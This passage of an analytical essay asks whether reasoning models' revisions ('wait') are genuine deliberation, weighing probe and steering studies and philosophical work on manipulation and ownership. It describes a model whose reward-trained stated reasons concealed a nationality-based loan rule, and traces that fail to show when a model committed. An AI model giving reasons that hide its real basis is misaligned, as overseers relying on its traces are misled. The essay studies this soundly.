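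The other question asks what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3, given a tuple (a fixed list) whose first item is 'abcd'. In Python 2 the command prints that item, but Python 3 requires brackets after `print`. The probe initially favours option B, which fits Python 2, and reaches 90% after R1 has considered each option. At step 38, R1 considers Python 3 and notices the difference between the versions. It corrects itself in the text, and the probe's prediction changes at around the same time.

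The Python trace is one of the best examples of a revision that responds to the problem. It also shows that R1 can still change its answer after a probe reads 90%. Stopping it at that point would have given the answer it later abandoned.

### Revisions in highly confident traces

*Reasoning Theater* states in its abstract that revisions occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The paper's figures support a weaker claim. The researchers called an MMLU trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer at least 90% throughout, and 215 of R1's 522 traces qualified. The outside reader marked the revisions, and the table gives the number per step (a paragraph of the trace).

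| Type of revision | Highly confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realization ("aha") | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 |

R1 revised about twice as often in the less confident traces, but its rate of 0.020 in the highly confident ones is still far from almost never. R1's overall rate was 0.038, so if these rates pool all the steps, highly confident traces supplied about 28% of the steps and 15% of the revisions. The "other" traces also don't all contain large shifts, since a trace that climbs gently from 85% to 99% belongs to that group.

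The way the researchers grouped the traces also favours their result. Suppose the probe starts out 92% confident in one answer, but a check halfway through the trace uncovers a mistake and the answer changes. The probe's confidence in the final answer was low at the start, so the trace and its successful revision fall into the less confident group. The highly confident group can contain only traces in which no revision overturned the answer. The table is therefore better evidence that revisions and changes of belief occur in the same traces than that doubt leads to revision.

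The definition of a revision adds another bias. The reader was instructed to be conservative and flag only "genuine course changes", so it may not have counted a "wait" followed by the same calculation and the same result. The performance view is mainly about such passages. If the reader followed its instructions, the table probably undercounts them, and the undercount may be largest where R1 was already sure.

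GPT-OSS also revised less often in highly confident traces, with 0.053 revisions per step compared with 0.096 in the others. It revised more when it was highly confident than R1 did when it wasn't. This may be partly because GPT-OSS writes longer paragraphs, but the comparison suggests that a model's general habits, as well as its confidence, affect how often it revises.

### Whether the shift or the revision comes first

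The probe's estimate should shift shortly before a revision if the revision expresses doubt the model already has, and afterwards if writing the revision causes the shift. Either order would link the text to the model's internal state more closely than counting revisions per trace can. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20% in the leading option's probability from one step to the next, and checked whether a revision occurred within ten steps.

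In R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere. This was not true on GPQA, although R1's reasoning otherwise looks most genuine there. Shifts were not noticeably more common after a revision on either benchmark.

For GPT-OSS, the main text describes the opposite order, with revisions coming before shifts, but the results in the appendix make this hard to rely on. On MMLU, GPT-OSS wrote a reconsideration after 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of the time without one, which resembles R1's pattern. On GPQA, revisions were less likely after a shift. Changing the window size or the threshold also changed the results substantially. The researchers conclude that no simple local relationship holds across models and questions.

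Even the clearest result, for R1 on MMLU, could come from differences between traces. Highly confident traces contain few revisions and, by definition, no large shifts in confidence. They therefore lower the revision rate in stretches without a shift, even if shifts and revisions occur in no particular order within any one trace.

The lack of a clear order also does not show that revisions are made without real doubt. The probe tracks only the choice among four options, and a model can lose confidence in a line of working without losing confidence in its answer. *ReasonOps* (2026) used a language model to classify 1,294 cases of backtracking in reasoning traces on GPQA questions. In 85.4% of them, the reasoning model was rechecking a single calculation or claim, and in 1.6% it gave up its strategy. Most such checks would not change the probe's reading, even if each responded to a real doubt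 about a number.

### What each view can claim

The Python trace and the lower rate of revision when the model is sure fit the view that the reasoning is the model's own. The evidence for a learned performance is the "New World Order" trace and the revisions that R1 wrote while the probe's output stayed steady.

The performance view could also explain the twofold difference. Hard questions produce tangled text, with more cases and longer calculations. A model could have learned to write "wait" after such text regardless of its confidence, and it would still revise more often on the questions it was less sure of. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare passages that look alike but differ in the model's confidence.

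Those who deny that the reasoning has an author can accept all of these results. Boppana and colleagues write of the model's "beliefs", but they measure the output of a classifier trained on the model's activations. A revision can depend on the state that the classifier detects even if there is no one who is in doubt.

They argue that the same model does both, depending on difficulty. R1 writes performative text when it already knows the answer, and its text tracks its progress when it has to work the answer out. On this account, whether a passage is performative depends on what the model can already do, so there is no single answer to whether R1's reasoning is deliberation or performance. This is persuasive, and the results for smaller models support it, but it leaves open why R1 writes so much when the text doesn't affect the answer. Biddulph's account, in which useless text survives because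 reward strengthens whole responses, could explain that.

### Traces as conversation

Boppana and colleagues explain the excess text with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Grice held that people in conversation normally cooperate by following four kinds of rule. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say what they have evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), and be clear (manner).

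A person or program that reads a trace to find out what the model is doing assumes that the model is a cooperative speaker. But training on outcomes rewards right answers, so any cooperation is incidental. The researchers argue that relevance and evidence usually help to produce right answers, which is why traces mostly stay on topic and avoid blatant falsehoods. The reward does not favour brevity or clarity, so a trace can run for pages without showing that the model settled on an answer at the start.

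The loan experiment is a counterexample on the quality of reasoning, because reward strengthened false reasons. Boppana and colleagues concede that their account does less to explain models that make up reasons after reaching an answer, and that R1's training used a more complicated reward than the account assumes.

Grice's rules also apply only when someone is talking to someone else. A student's rough notes often break the rules of quantity and manner, but that doesn't make them a performance. If a trace is working space, it doesn't need to state the answer early. Whether or not it is working space, the omission causes the same practical problem for anyone who relies on the trace to monitor the model.

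### Writing on after the answer has settled

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens, which passes an internal state through the network's output layer to see which words it makes most likely. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text so far contained that answer. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps.

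The researchers then sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, which they call "confabulated steps", made up 58.0% of 168,302 detections. In these steps, the probability hardly changed while the model kept writing. When they cut traces short at steps of only this type, accuracy was about 8 points higher than when they cut the same traces at random steps. Replacing the text of such steps with other text left accuracy almost unchanged.

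Li and colleagues' results agree with *Reasoning Theater* that a lot of text comes after the answer has formed, but the two studies disagree about difficulty. Li and colleagues found that confabulated steps were the most common type on both easy and hard questions. The agreement between internal state and text also tended to be lowest where reasoning improved accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and test), which is the opposite of what *Reasoning Theater* would lead us to expect. However, a single planning test drives much of this correlation.

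I would trust the cutting and replacement experiments more than the 61.9%.

Li and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct answer rather than of the answer the model gave. A confidently wrong model therefore counts as uncommitted, and because its text doesn't contain the correct answer either, the step counts as agreement. They also report that 85% of confabulated steps occurred without "premature convergence", in which the internal signal settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model usually decided first and then kept writing.

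The study also compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to copy R1's traces. At 32 billion parameters, the share of confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while high-confidence contradictions between the internal signal and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. There was little change at 7 billion. Copying R1 therefore did more than add filler, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of reward, and the study doesn't examine revisions separately.

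In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence in traces from three models. They found that confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The models kept hedging and rechecking after the boundary, but this had almost no effect on the answer. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it.

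That supports the performance view less than it appears to. The boundary is the point where the model settles on its final answer, so a check that overturned an answer would normally come before it. The checks that come after it will therefore appear to have no effect. Scalena and colleagues also found real changes of mind earlier, where models gave an average probability of 0.69 to answers they later dropped. They caution that forcing an answer may make a model commit when it would have kept deliberating.

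Scalena and colleagues also disagree with Boppana and colleagues about what determines the amount of idle text. They found that it depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions. Google's Gemma 4 typically settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%. However, they left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which may have removed many of the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning.

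### Tone and length as signs of difficulty

An earlier study looked for signs of confidence in the models' wording. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared four models trained to copy R1 with ordinary chat models of the same size on knights-and-knaves puzzles and the number game Countdown. The R1-style models began more sentences with words such as "wait" and "hmm" as the puzzles got harder. Sentences that expressed reflection also had a lower average probability, which the researchers interpret as higher uncertainty.

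The first result fits *Reasoning Theater*, at least loosely. The second is based on a sentence's probability, which reflects how predictable its wording is rather than confidence in an answer, and there are many ways to start a sentence. The least probable sentences from the smallest R1-style model included "Hmm." at 0.05, but also "That fits." at 0.15 and "Good." at 0.03, which hardly express doubt. Uncertainty measured this way rose with difficulty on Countdown but fell with difficulty on the logic puzzles, perhaps because the models kept restating the clues.

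Yang and colleagues also claim that R1-style models separate easy from hard puzzles in their early layers and blur the difference later. Their clustering scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, all lie between about −0.05 and 0.01. Scores this close to zero mean the groups overlap at every depth in both kinds of model. Since these models learned their tone by imitation, the study provides little evidence about what reward does.

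Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, doubt that the amount of reasoning tracks difficulty at all. In the maze experiment that co-author Kambhampati later cited, they trained a small network from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written trace of the A\* algorithm solving it. The length of that trace is an exact measure of the maze's difficulty. On new mazes of the same type, the length of the model's reasoning roughly followed the length of A\*'s trace, but on some other types the relationship disappeared. On grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

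Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how familiar a problem is, not how hard it is, and Boppana and colleagues took the term "performative" from their paper. But the network Palod and colleagues studied failed 95% of the simplest problems, so its long output may show only that it couldn't solve them. It was also never trained on reward, and its working contained no "wait". In the larger GPT-OSS traces that Scalena and colleagues studied, length did reflect something about how the model reached its answer, since traces in which it changed its guess were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (about 690 tokens against 310).

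### What a probe can show

All the claims about early answers rely on the inference that if a classifier can predict the answer, the model has decided on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) identifies one way this inference can fail. Just before a model writes the name of an option, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name, so the classifier may be detecting the next word instead of the decision.

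Researchers trained two probes on the same positions in a trace, just before the model mentioned an option it would later reject. One probe predicted the option about to appear and the other predicted the final answer. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a synthetic puzzle, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1% of the time, which is close to chance. The final answer became easy to detect only just before the model wrote it. The second probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer and right 85.7% of the time one token before it.

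The result didn't carry over to the setting that matters most here, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model that Han and colleagues tested on MMLU with a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The final answer was much easier to detect than the next option the model would mention, even before it had mentioned any. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was detecting something about the model's answer, not just solving the question itself. The next-word problem therefore probably doesn't explain Boppana and colleagues' findings on MMLU, although nobody has run this test on R1.

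Results also depend on the point in the reasoning at which researchers apply a probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes models that can abstain from acting. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision barely better than a method that used only the text, but at the end its prediction was nearly perfect. By then the probe may be detecting a decision the model has just written down, so its agreement with the text is not evidence that the model decided before writing.

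A probe that correctly detects the coming answer may be detecting a leaning rather than a settled answer. The reasoning that follows can still be a real check, like the one on the stove, if a surprising result would change the answer, as it did in the Python trace. A probe reading alone can't show that an answer is settled, because it can't establish that contrary evidence in the trace wouldn't change it.

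Researchers can test this more directly by changing the model's internal state and seeing how the text changes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, and in some cases it succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. They then pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the models also deliberated longer. When the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new choice instead of arguing against it.

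This is better evidence than a probe alone that an early internal state helps determine the decision. The longer deliberation might mean that the written reasoning responds to a conflict inside the model, as the deliberation view predicts, but changing a model's activations could also lengthen the text just by disrupting the model. The justifications fit the performance view better. A yes-or-no choice about a tool is also much more like one of R1's recall questions than a long derivation, where the model may not lean towards any answer until it has worked through the problem.

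## Whether a history of reward disqualifies a way of thinking

Suppose experiments had settled how models use revisions and when they make them, and the results favoured deliberation. Deleting a "wait" and the check after it would make the answer wrong, and signs of trouble would appear in the model's internal state just before the "wait". Someone could still object that the model revises only because training rewarded right answers, so the habit belongs to the training and not to the model.

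This objection is about how the habit arose, so experiments on traces can't settle it. Philosophers have long argued about people whose outlook has a suspicious origin, usually to decide whether those people are free or deserve blame. Whether a person owns a thought is a different question, so the philosophers' arguments need some adjusting to apply here.

### How reward gives an inner state its job

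The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), treats learning by reward as the way thoughts come to explain actions. He wanted to show how the meaning of an inner state can affect what someone does. A thing's meaning often has no bearing on what it causes. In his example, quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, a soprano's high notes shatter a glass, but the meaning of her words plays no part, since meaningless sounds would have broken it too. If beliefs worked like that, what people believe would never explain what they do.

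Dretske's solution depends on learning. In his example, a rat is in a cage with a light and a lever, and pressing the lever releases food only while the light is on. The rat has a perceptual state that occurs when the light is on, but at first this state doesn't make the rat press the lever. After training, it does. On Dretske's account, training connected the state to the pressing because the state indicated the light. Indicating the light is now the state's function, so the state represents the light, and it can misrepresent the light if something else triggers it in the dark.

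Dretske's account distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Pressing a doorbell is the triggering cause of the ring. The electrician's wiring of the house is the structuring cause, because it is the reason that pressing the button rings a bell. What an inner state indicates acts as a structuring cause by explaining why the state controls the behaviour it does.

We can apply the argument to a trained "wait" as follows.

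1. What an inner state indicates explains a behaviour if the state came to cause the behaviour because of what it indicates.
2. Reward on final answers can bring this about. If some state of the network goes along with slips in the working, and writing "wait" in that state leads to more right answers, training strengthens the link between the state and "wait".
3. So when the trained model writes "wait" in that state, the fact that the state indicates a slip is part of the explanation.

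If this is right, the objection has things backwards, because reward is what made a slip into the model's reason for stopping.

Ward and colleagues' experiment on backtracking suggests that training can lead a model to use an existing internal state for a new purpose. But their model learned by copying R1's reasoning traces, so the experiment doesn't show that reward can do the same.

Dretske's notion of indication is also very strict. A state indicates that the light is on only if, given certain background conditions, the state's occurrence guarantees that the light is on. No known state of a language model tracks the model's mistakes that well. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske fails to account for representation by combining correlation with function, although he thinks the failure points towards a better theory. For a trained "wait", a looser version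 would probably be enough, in which a mistake is more likely when the state occurs but not certain.

The "because" in the first premise is harder to satisfy. The state must have gained control of "wait" because it correlated with slips, but the training update strengthens whole responses whether or not that correlation contributed to the reward. Whether a particular "wait" meets Dretske's condition therefore depends on why it increased reward.

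### Learning to check for marks

People acquire many of their checking habits in much the same way. For example, a pupil learns to test her multiplications by casting out nines. She reduces each number to one digit by repeatedly adding its digits, then checks that the product of the factors' digits reduces to the same digit as her answer. For $47 \times 23 = 1081$, the factors reduce to 2 and 5, whose product, 10, reduces to 1. The answer also reduces to 1, so it passes. If she had written 1071, which reduces to 9, she would have caught the mistake.

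A student may have no idea why her method of checking sums works, and may have learned it only because wrong answers lost her marks. We would still say that she checked the sum and found the error herself. The check is still hers even though some wrong answers would pass it.

The comparison is limited because a pupil who finds the method useless can drop it, whereas a model gets no more feedback on its habits once training ends. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on LessWrong, points out that agents with a training cut-off stop learning and only act, whereas people do both at once. But the end of learning doesn't seem to change whether a habit is one's own. If the pupil left school and never had another sum marked, her checks would still be her own.

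A stronger worry is that the pupil might check her work to get marks rather than to get the sum right. One might conclude that the model writes "wait" to get its reward, just as the rat presses its lever to get food.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that a trained network need not aim for the reward used to train it. *Two notions of a goal* also discusses his argument. Applied to the kind of training R1-Zero had, the argument has three steps.

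1. Reward acts on a network by changing it, so that it becomes more likely to repeat the computations that led to the reward.
2. Those computations can concern the task alone.
3. A network can therefore come to earn high reward without representing reward, let alone wanting it.

Turner imagines a robot that gets a point whenever it puts trash in a can. At that moment its computations are about trash and cans, so the point strengthens those computations. If the robot later discovers that a button gives out the points, it has no particular reason to press the button, because nothing in its training strengthened thoughts about buttons.

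Some people reply that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce networks that seek it. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't make that their aim. Selection also can't favour seeking reward over seeking something that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favours seeking the goal, seeking red things and seeking reward equally.

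Turner's critics argue that once a network understands its situation, choosing whatever it expects to score well will earn more reward than doing the task whenever the two differ, so training should gradually favour it. Turner has since conceded part of this. He had overlooked that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that a model happens to have. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

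A habit's reward history does not settle what the habit now aims at, if it aims at anything. A model might write "wait" to get the answer right, to get a reward, or for no purpose at all. Deciding between these requires evidence about the model beyond its training history.

### A goddess, four murders and a strict upbringing

The philosophers who worry most about origins start from cases of manipulation. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will decide after careful thought to bring it about. Fischer quotes Mele's argument in *The Zygote Argument remixed*.

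1. Because of the way Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, Ernie's zygote does not differ significantly from any other zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele himself is undecided about the first premise.

Derk Pereboom's version, in *Four Views on Free Will*, by Fischer, Kane and colleagues, has four cases. In each one, Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal gain after reasoning selfishly, as he often does. In Case 1, neuroscientists steer his reasoning by pressing buttons just before he begins. In Case 2, they programmed him at the start of his life. In Case 3, his home and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist. In Case 4, he had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds that Plum isn't responsible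 in Case 1, sees no relevant difference between each case and the next, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. He argues that the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determined the killing in every case.

Case 3 is closest to outcome-based reinforcement learning. According to the argument, a way of thinking is not an agent's own if factors beyond its control fixed it. Training fixed the model's tendency to write "wait", and the model had no control over the training, so the argument implies that the tendency is not the model's own.

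Neither example supports the first of those claims. In all four versions of his case, Pereboom stipulates that Plum's decision results from deliberation that responds to reasons. Mele describes Ernie as a "reliable deliberator". Mele and Pereboom question whether Plum and Ernie can be blamed for what they decide, but they take it for granted that both men deliberate. If Plum's deliberation can be real while neuroscientists manipulate his brain, a history of reward doesn't show that a model's deliberation isn't real.

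Pereboom's argument is also little help to anyone who believes that models perform while people think. He means his conclusion to cover everyone in a deterministic world, so if the argument shows that a model's "wait" isn't its own, it also shows that a pupil's learned habit of checking her sums isn't her own.

One possible difference between the manipulation cases and a model is that models sample their words at random, so nothing strictly determines that a model writes "wait". This difference doesn't matter much. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes similar cases that involve some chance. In one, manipulators give a gentle woman murderous values but leave it to chance which of two neighbours she chooses to kill. If she isn't responsible for killing the one she picks, adding chance to a manipulated process doesn't restore responsibility.

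The other difference is that the reward came from a program that compares answers and has no intentions. Pereboom responds to this too. He imagines that a machine that arose by accident puts Plum in the same states, and he thinks this makes no difference.

Fischer agrees that designers' intentions don't matter, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He starts with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie by accident despite using contraception. Nobody would think their plans affect whether Ernie is responsible thirty years later. Fischer then adds intentions step by step, until the couple conceive Ernie precisely so that he will do what he does, and finds no point at which responsibility disappears. He also considers a robot that implants the zygote after a random-number generator registers a 1, and then replaces the robot with Diana. Ernie seems responsible if we start from the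 couple or the robot, and not responsible if we start from Diana. Fischer calls this a stalemate.

By Fischer's reasoning, it doesn't matter whether DeepSeek hoped that R1-Zero would learn to reflect or was surprised when it did. Mickelson thinks that Ernie does lack free will, but because of luck in how he was made, not because of determinism. Like everyone else, a model has no more say than Ernie in how it was made.

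### Changing a mind that already exists

A different kind of case best supports the objection. In another of Mele's examples, which De Marco and Cyr retell, Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of a killer called Chuck. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour, reflects that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his murders but Sally is not responsible for hers, even though they now reason alike. The judgement doesn't seem to depend on someone having changed her deliberately, because many would say the same if a freak electromagnetic storm had done it.

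Sally had values of her own, which the change bypassed, whereas Ernie had none for Diana to bypass because she did all her work before he existed.

R1-Zero looks more like Ernie, because it started as a base model, which continues text in any voice and has no settled outlook for training to override. The loan experiment is more like what happened to Sally overnight, because Arditi and colleagues started from a finished chat model. Even if the nationality rule came from the researchers, as seems natural to say, the recommendation was still the trained model's.

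Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that when someone else interferes directly in the process that produces an act, the act isn't an exercise of the agent's intentional agency. On his view, Plum in Case 1 isn't to blame for the murder, and it isn't properly his intentional action either. This gives a principled reason to distinguish intervening during a run from training by reward, two things the debate about models often conflates. When researchers add "Wait" to a trace or push a model's activations during a run, they intervene in the process that produces the revision. Training by reward is over before the run begins, so Buckareff's argument doesn't apply to it.

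### Taking a habit as one's own

Some philosophers hold that an agent's history matters because the agent has to do certain things in it. In his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will*, Fischer says that people are responsible for what results from their own mechanism, if that mechanism responds to reasons. By "mechanism" he means only the way an action comes about, such as through ordinary practical reasoning. He argues that if a neurosurgeon implanted a new pattern of responding to reasons in an agent, the pattern would be the neurosurgeon's and not the agent's.

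In *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. This means seeing their choices as having effects in the world, accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices, and basing this view of themselves on appropriate evidence.

In John Christman's account of autonomy, whether a desire is a person's own depends on her attitude to how it developed. It is her own if she didn't resist that development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had, as long as nothing was impairing her ability to reflect.

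The argument that a trained "wait" isn't the model's own deliberation needs two premises. The first is that a way of thinking is an agent's own only if the agent has adopted it or would accept how it arose. The second is that a model trained by reward meets neither condition. The second premise is fairly safe, since a model doesn't observe its training and DeepSeek chose the "I" in R1's traces. Someone could ask the trained model whether it would have resisted learning to write "wait", but its answer would come from the same training. Christman requires that such reflection be unimpaired, which can't be checked here because training has shaped how every version of the model reflects.

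The first premise is too strict for individual thoughts. A six-year-old who counts her marbles twice has hardly taken responsibility for her mechanism in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, but the second count is still her own. Their condition makes more sense for praise and blame, which they designed it for, and there it may well be a reason not to blame models.

Some theorists prefer a weaker, negative condition, which requires only that nothing of the wrong kind happened to the agent, such as Sally's night. A positive condition requires that the agent did something to make the mechanism its own. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), a review of Mele's later book, agrees with him that responsibility depends on history but argues for a positive condition over a negative one. The choice matters for models. R1-Zero would probably meet a negative condition, because training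 didn't override an existing outlook, but would probably fail a positive one.

### The reply that origins don't matter

Harry Frankfurt rejects all historical conditions. In a passage that De Marco and Cyr quote, he writes that how freely and autonomously people choose does "not depend on the origin of the conditions" that lead them to choose. On this view only what is going on in the agent around the time of the choice counts. In premises:

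1. Whether a thought is an agent's own depends on how the agent is organized when it has the thought.
2. Two agents can be organized in the same way and have different histories.
3. So a history of reward can't by itself make a thought any less the agent's own.

This implies that Sally is as responsible as Chuck, which is uncomfortable. De Marco and Cyr report that one defender, Michael McKenna, tries to make this easier to accept by starting with ordinary people in a deterministic world, asking us to keep an open mind about their responsibility, and then extending that attitude to manipulated people. He also mentions the sudden changes that new parents and religious converts report, which rarely make us doubt that their new values are their own. Pereboom replies that we should give equal attention to an agent's present abilities and the hidden causes of its behaviour, and that Plum still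 doesn't seem responsible when we do.

Fischer has suggested that our discomfort about manipulated agents concerns their autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. This does little to show that a trained model's reasoning is its own, since owning a thought is closer to autonomy than to responsibility.

Frankfurt's reply seems right about a trained "wait". If two networks had identical weights, one from reward and the other from a freak accident, it would be strange to say that only one of them checked its work. But the reply doesn't show that either network deliberates. Frankfurt's own account requires a person to want to be moved by the desires that move them, and nobody has shown that a reasoning model meets this requirement.

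The reply also seems to threaten the third mark of authored deliberation, that steps persist because they help to get things right. That mark concerns history, which on Frankfurt's view can't matter to ownership. One response is to treat the history as evidence: we rarely know how a network is organized inside, but we often know what its training rewarded, and that helps us predict what a habit will do on new problems. Dretske offers another response, that history determines what an inner state represents, so two identical networks with different histories might represent different things. The first response is enough for deciding whether to trust a check.

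### What the selection favoured

Even if reward doesn't disqualify a habit, it still matters what the reward favoured. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) gives the general form of this worry in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues that evolution has strongly shaped what people value, so anyone who thinks some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes has to explain how evolution's influence relates to those independent truths.

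If there is no relation, then letting evolution shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might reach the island but only by luck. Street argues that reflection can't correct the course, because we can test our values only against other values, which evolution has also shaped. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

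The alternative is that there is a relation, because seeing the truth about value helped our ancestors to survive. Street calls this the tracking account, and she thinks a simpler explanation is better. Judging that they should care for their children led people to do so, and they left more descendants whether or not the judgement was true. On this "adaptive link" account, a value judgement connects a circumstance to a useful response, a little like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

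A "wait" could be an adaptive link in the same sense. Perhaps the model writes it after anything that looks like a final answer, whether or not the answer contains a mistake, because writing it there led to reward. Under both accounts, reward would make the phrase more common.

But Street accepts that evolution selected animals for noticing fires and predators, because failing to notice one is obviously bad for them. A mistake in a calculation is more like a fire than like a moral truth, because it makes the final answer wrong and so loses the reward. A habit of noticing mistakes can therefore be rewarded precisely because the mistakes are there, which means that selection by reward can track the truth in mathematics.

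In the loan experiment, nothing in training pushed the model's written reasons about income and expenses to be true. Reflecting in those terms wouldn't have exposed the nationality rule, because the same reward had shaped the model's judgement of what counted as a worrying deficit. Street's metaphor of contaminated tools fits that model well. A model that solves equations has a cleaner tool, since it can substitute a root into the original equation and get a result that its training didn't determine.

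### The same words from two models

Whether a revision is deliberation or performance depends on why the habit led to reward. Suppose two models learn, for different reasons, to write "wait, let me check" after reaching a result. As with R1-Zero, the reward program gives a point only if the right answer is in a box.

Model A always puts its answer in a box, but its first result is right only 56% of the time. When it writes the phrase, it rechecks its working and corrects some mistakes. Model B is better at mathematics and gets 70% of its first results right, but it leaves out the box in a fifth of its responses. When it writes the phrase, it repeats its working without catching any mistakes, then restates the answer in a box.

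| Out of 100 attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first result | 56 | 70 |
| Points without the phrase | 56 | 56 |
| Points with the phrase | 70 | 70 |
| Where the extra 14 points come from | Corrected mistakes | Right answers that had lacked a box |

The phrase raises the average reward by 14 points out of 100 in both models, so the training update reinforces it about equally. A researcher who saw only the rewards and the frequency of "wait" couldn't tell the models apart.

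Someone who read the two models' traces couldn't do so either. Asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, both models might write that there are $50 + 33 - 16 = 67$, since 16 of the numbers are divisible by both. Both might then write, "Wait, let me check. 50 + 33 = 83, and 83 − 16 = 67," and put 67 in a box.

The difference appears if a researcher changes the first result to 77 and lets each model continue. Model A writes that 83 − 16 is 67, not 77, and corrects its answer. Model B writes that 83 − 16 = 77 and puts 77 in the box. Model B's phrase served to introduce the boxed answer, though the wording doesn't show this. The researcher could also stop requiring the box, add a small penalty for length, and continue training. Model A's habit should survive because it still earns points, while Model B's should fade.

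Model A's "wait" counts as authored deliberation under the working definition, while Model B's phrase is a learned performance, even though it helped the model score. The same kind of reward produced both, so being shaped by reward can't be what separates them. It is also wrong to say that Model B writes the phrase to get the box accepted. Turner's argument applies to Model B as much as to Model A, and Model B may represent nothing about the box beyond a tendency to end that way.

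Real models are unlikely to divide so neatly, since one model's "wait" may catch mistakes in some places and do nothing useful in others. A habit's function can also change during training. If Model B were then trained on problems where its repeated working sometimes differed from its first attempt, the differences would begin to earn reward, and this could turn an empty repetition into a check. The opposite change produces vestigial reasoning, where a check that once caught mistakes continues after it is no longer needed. In either case, how the habit began is a poor guide to whether the model is checking anything now.
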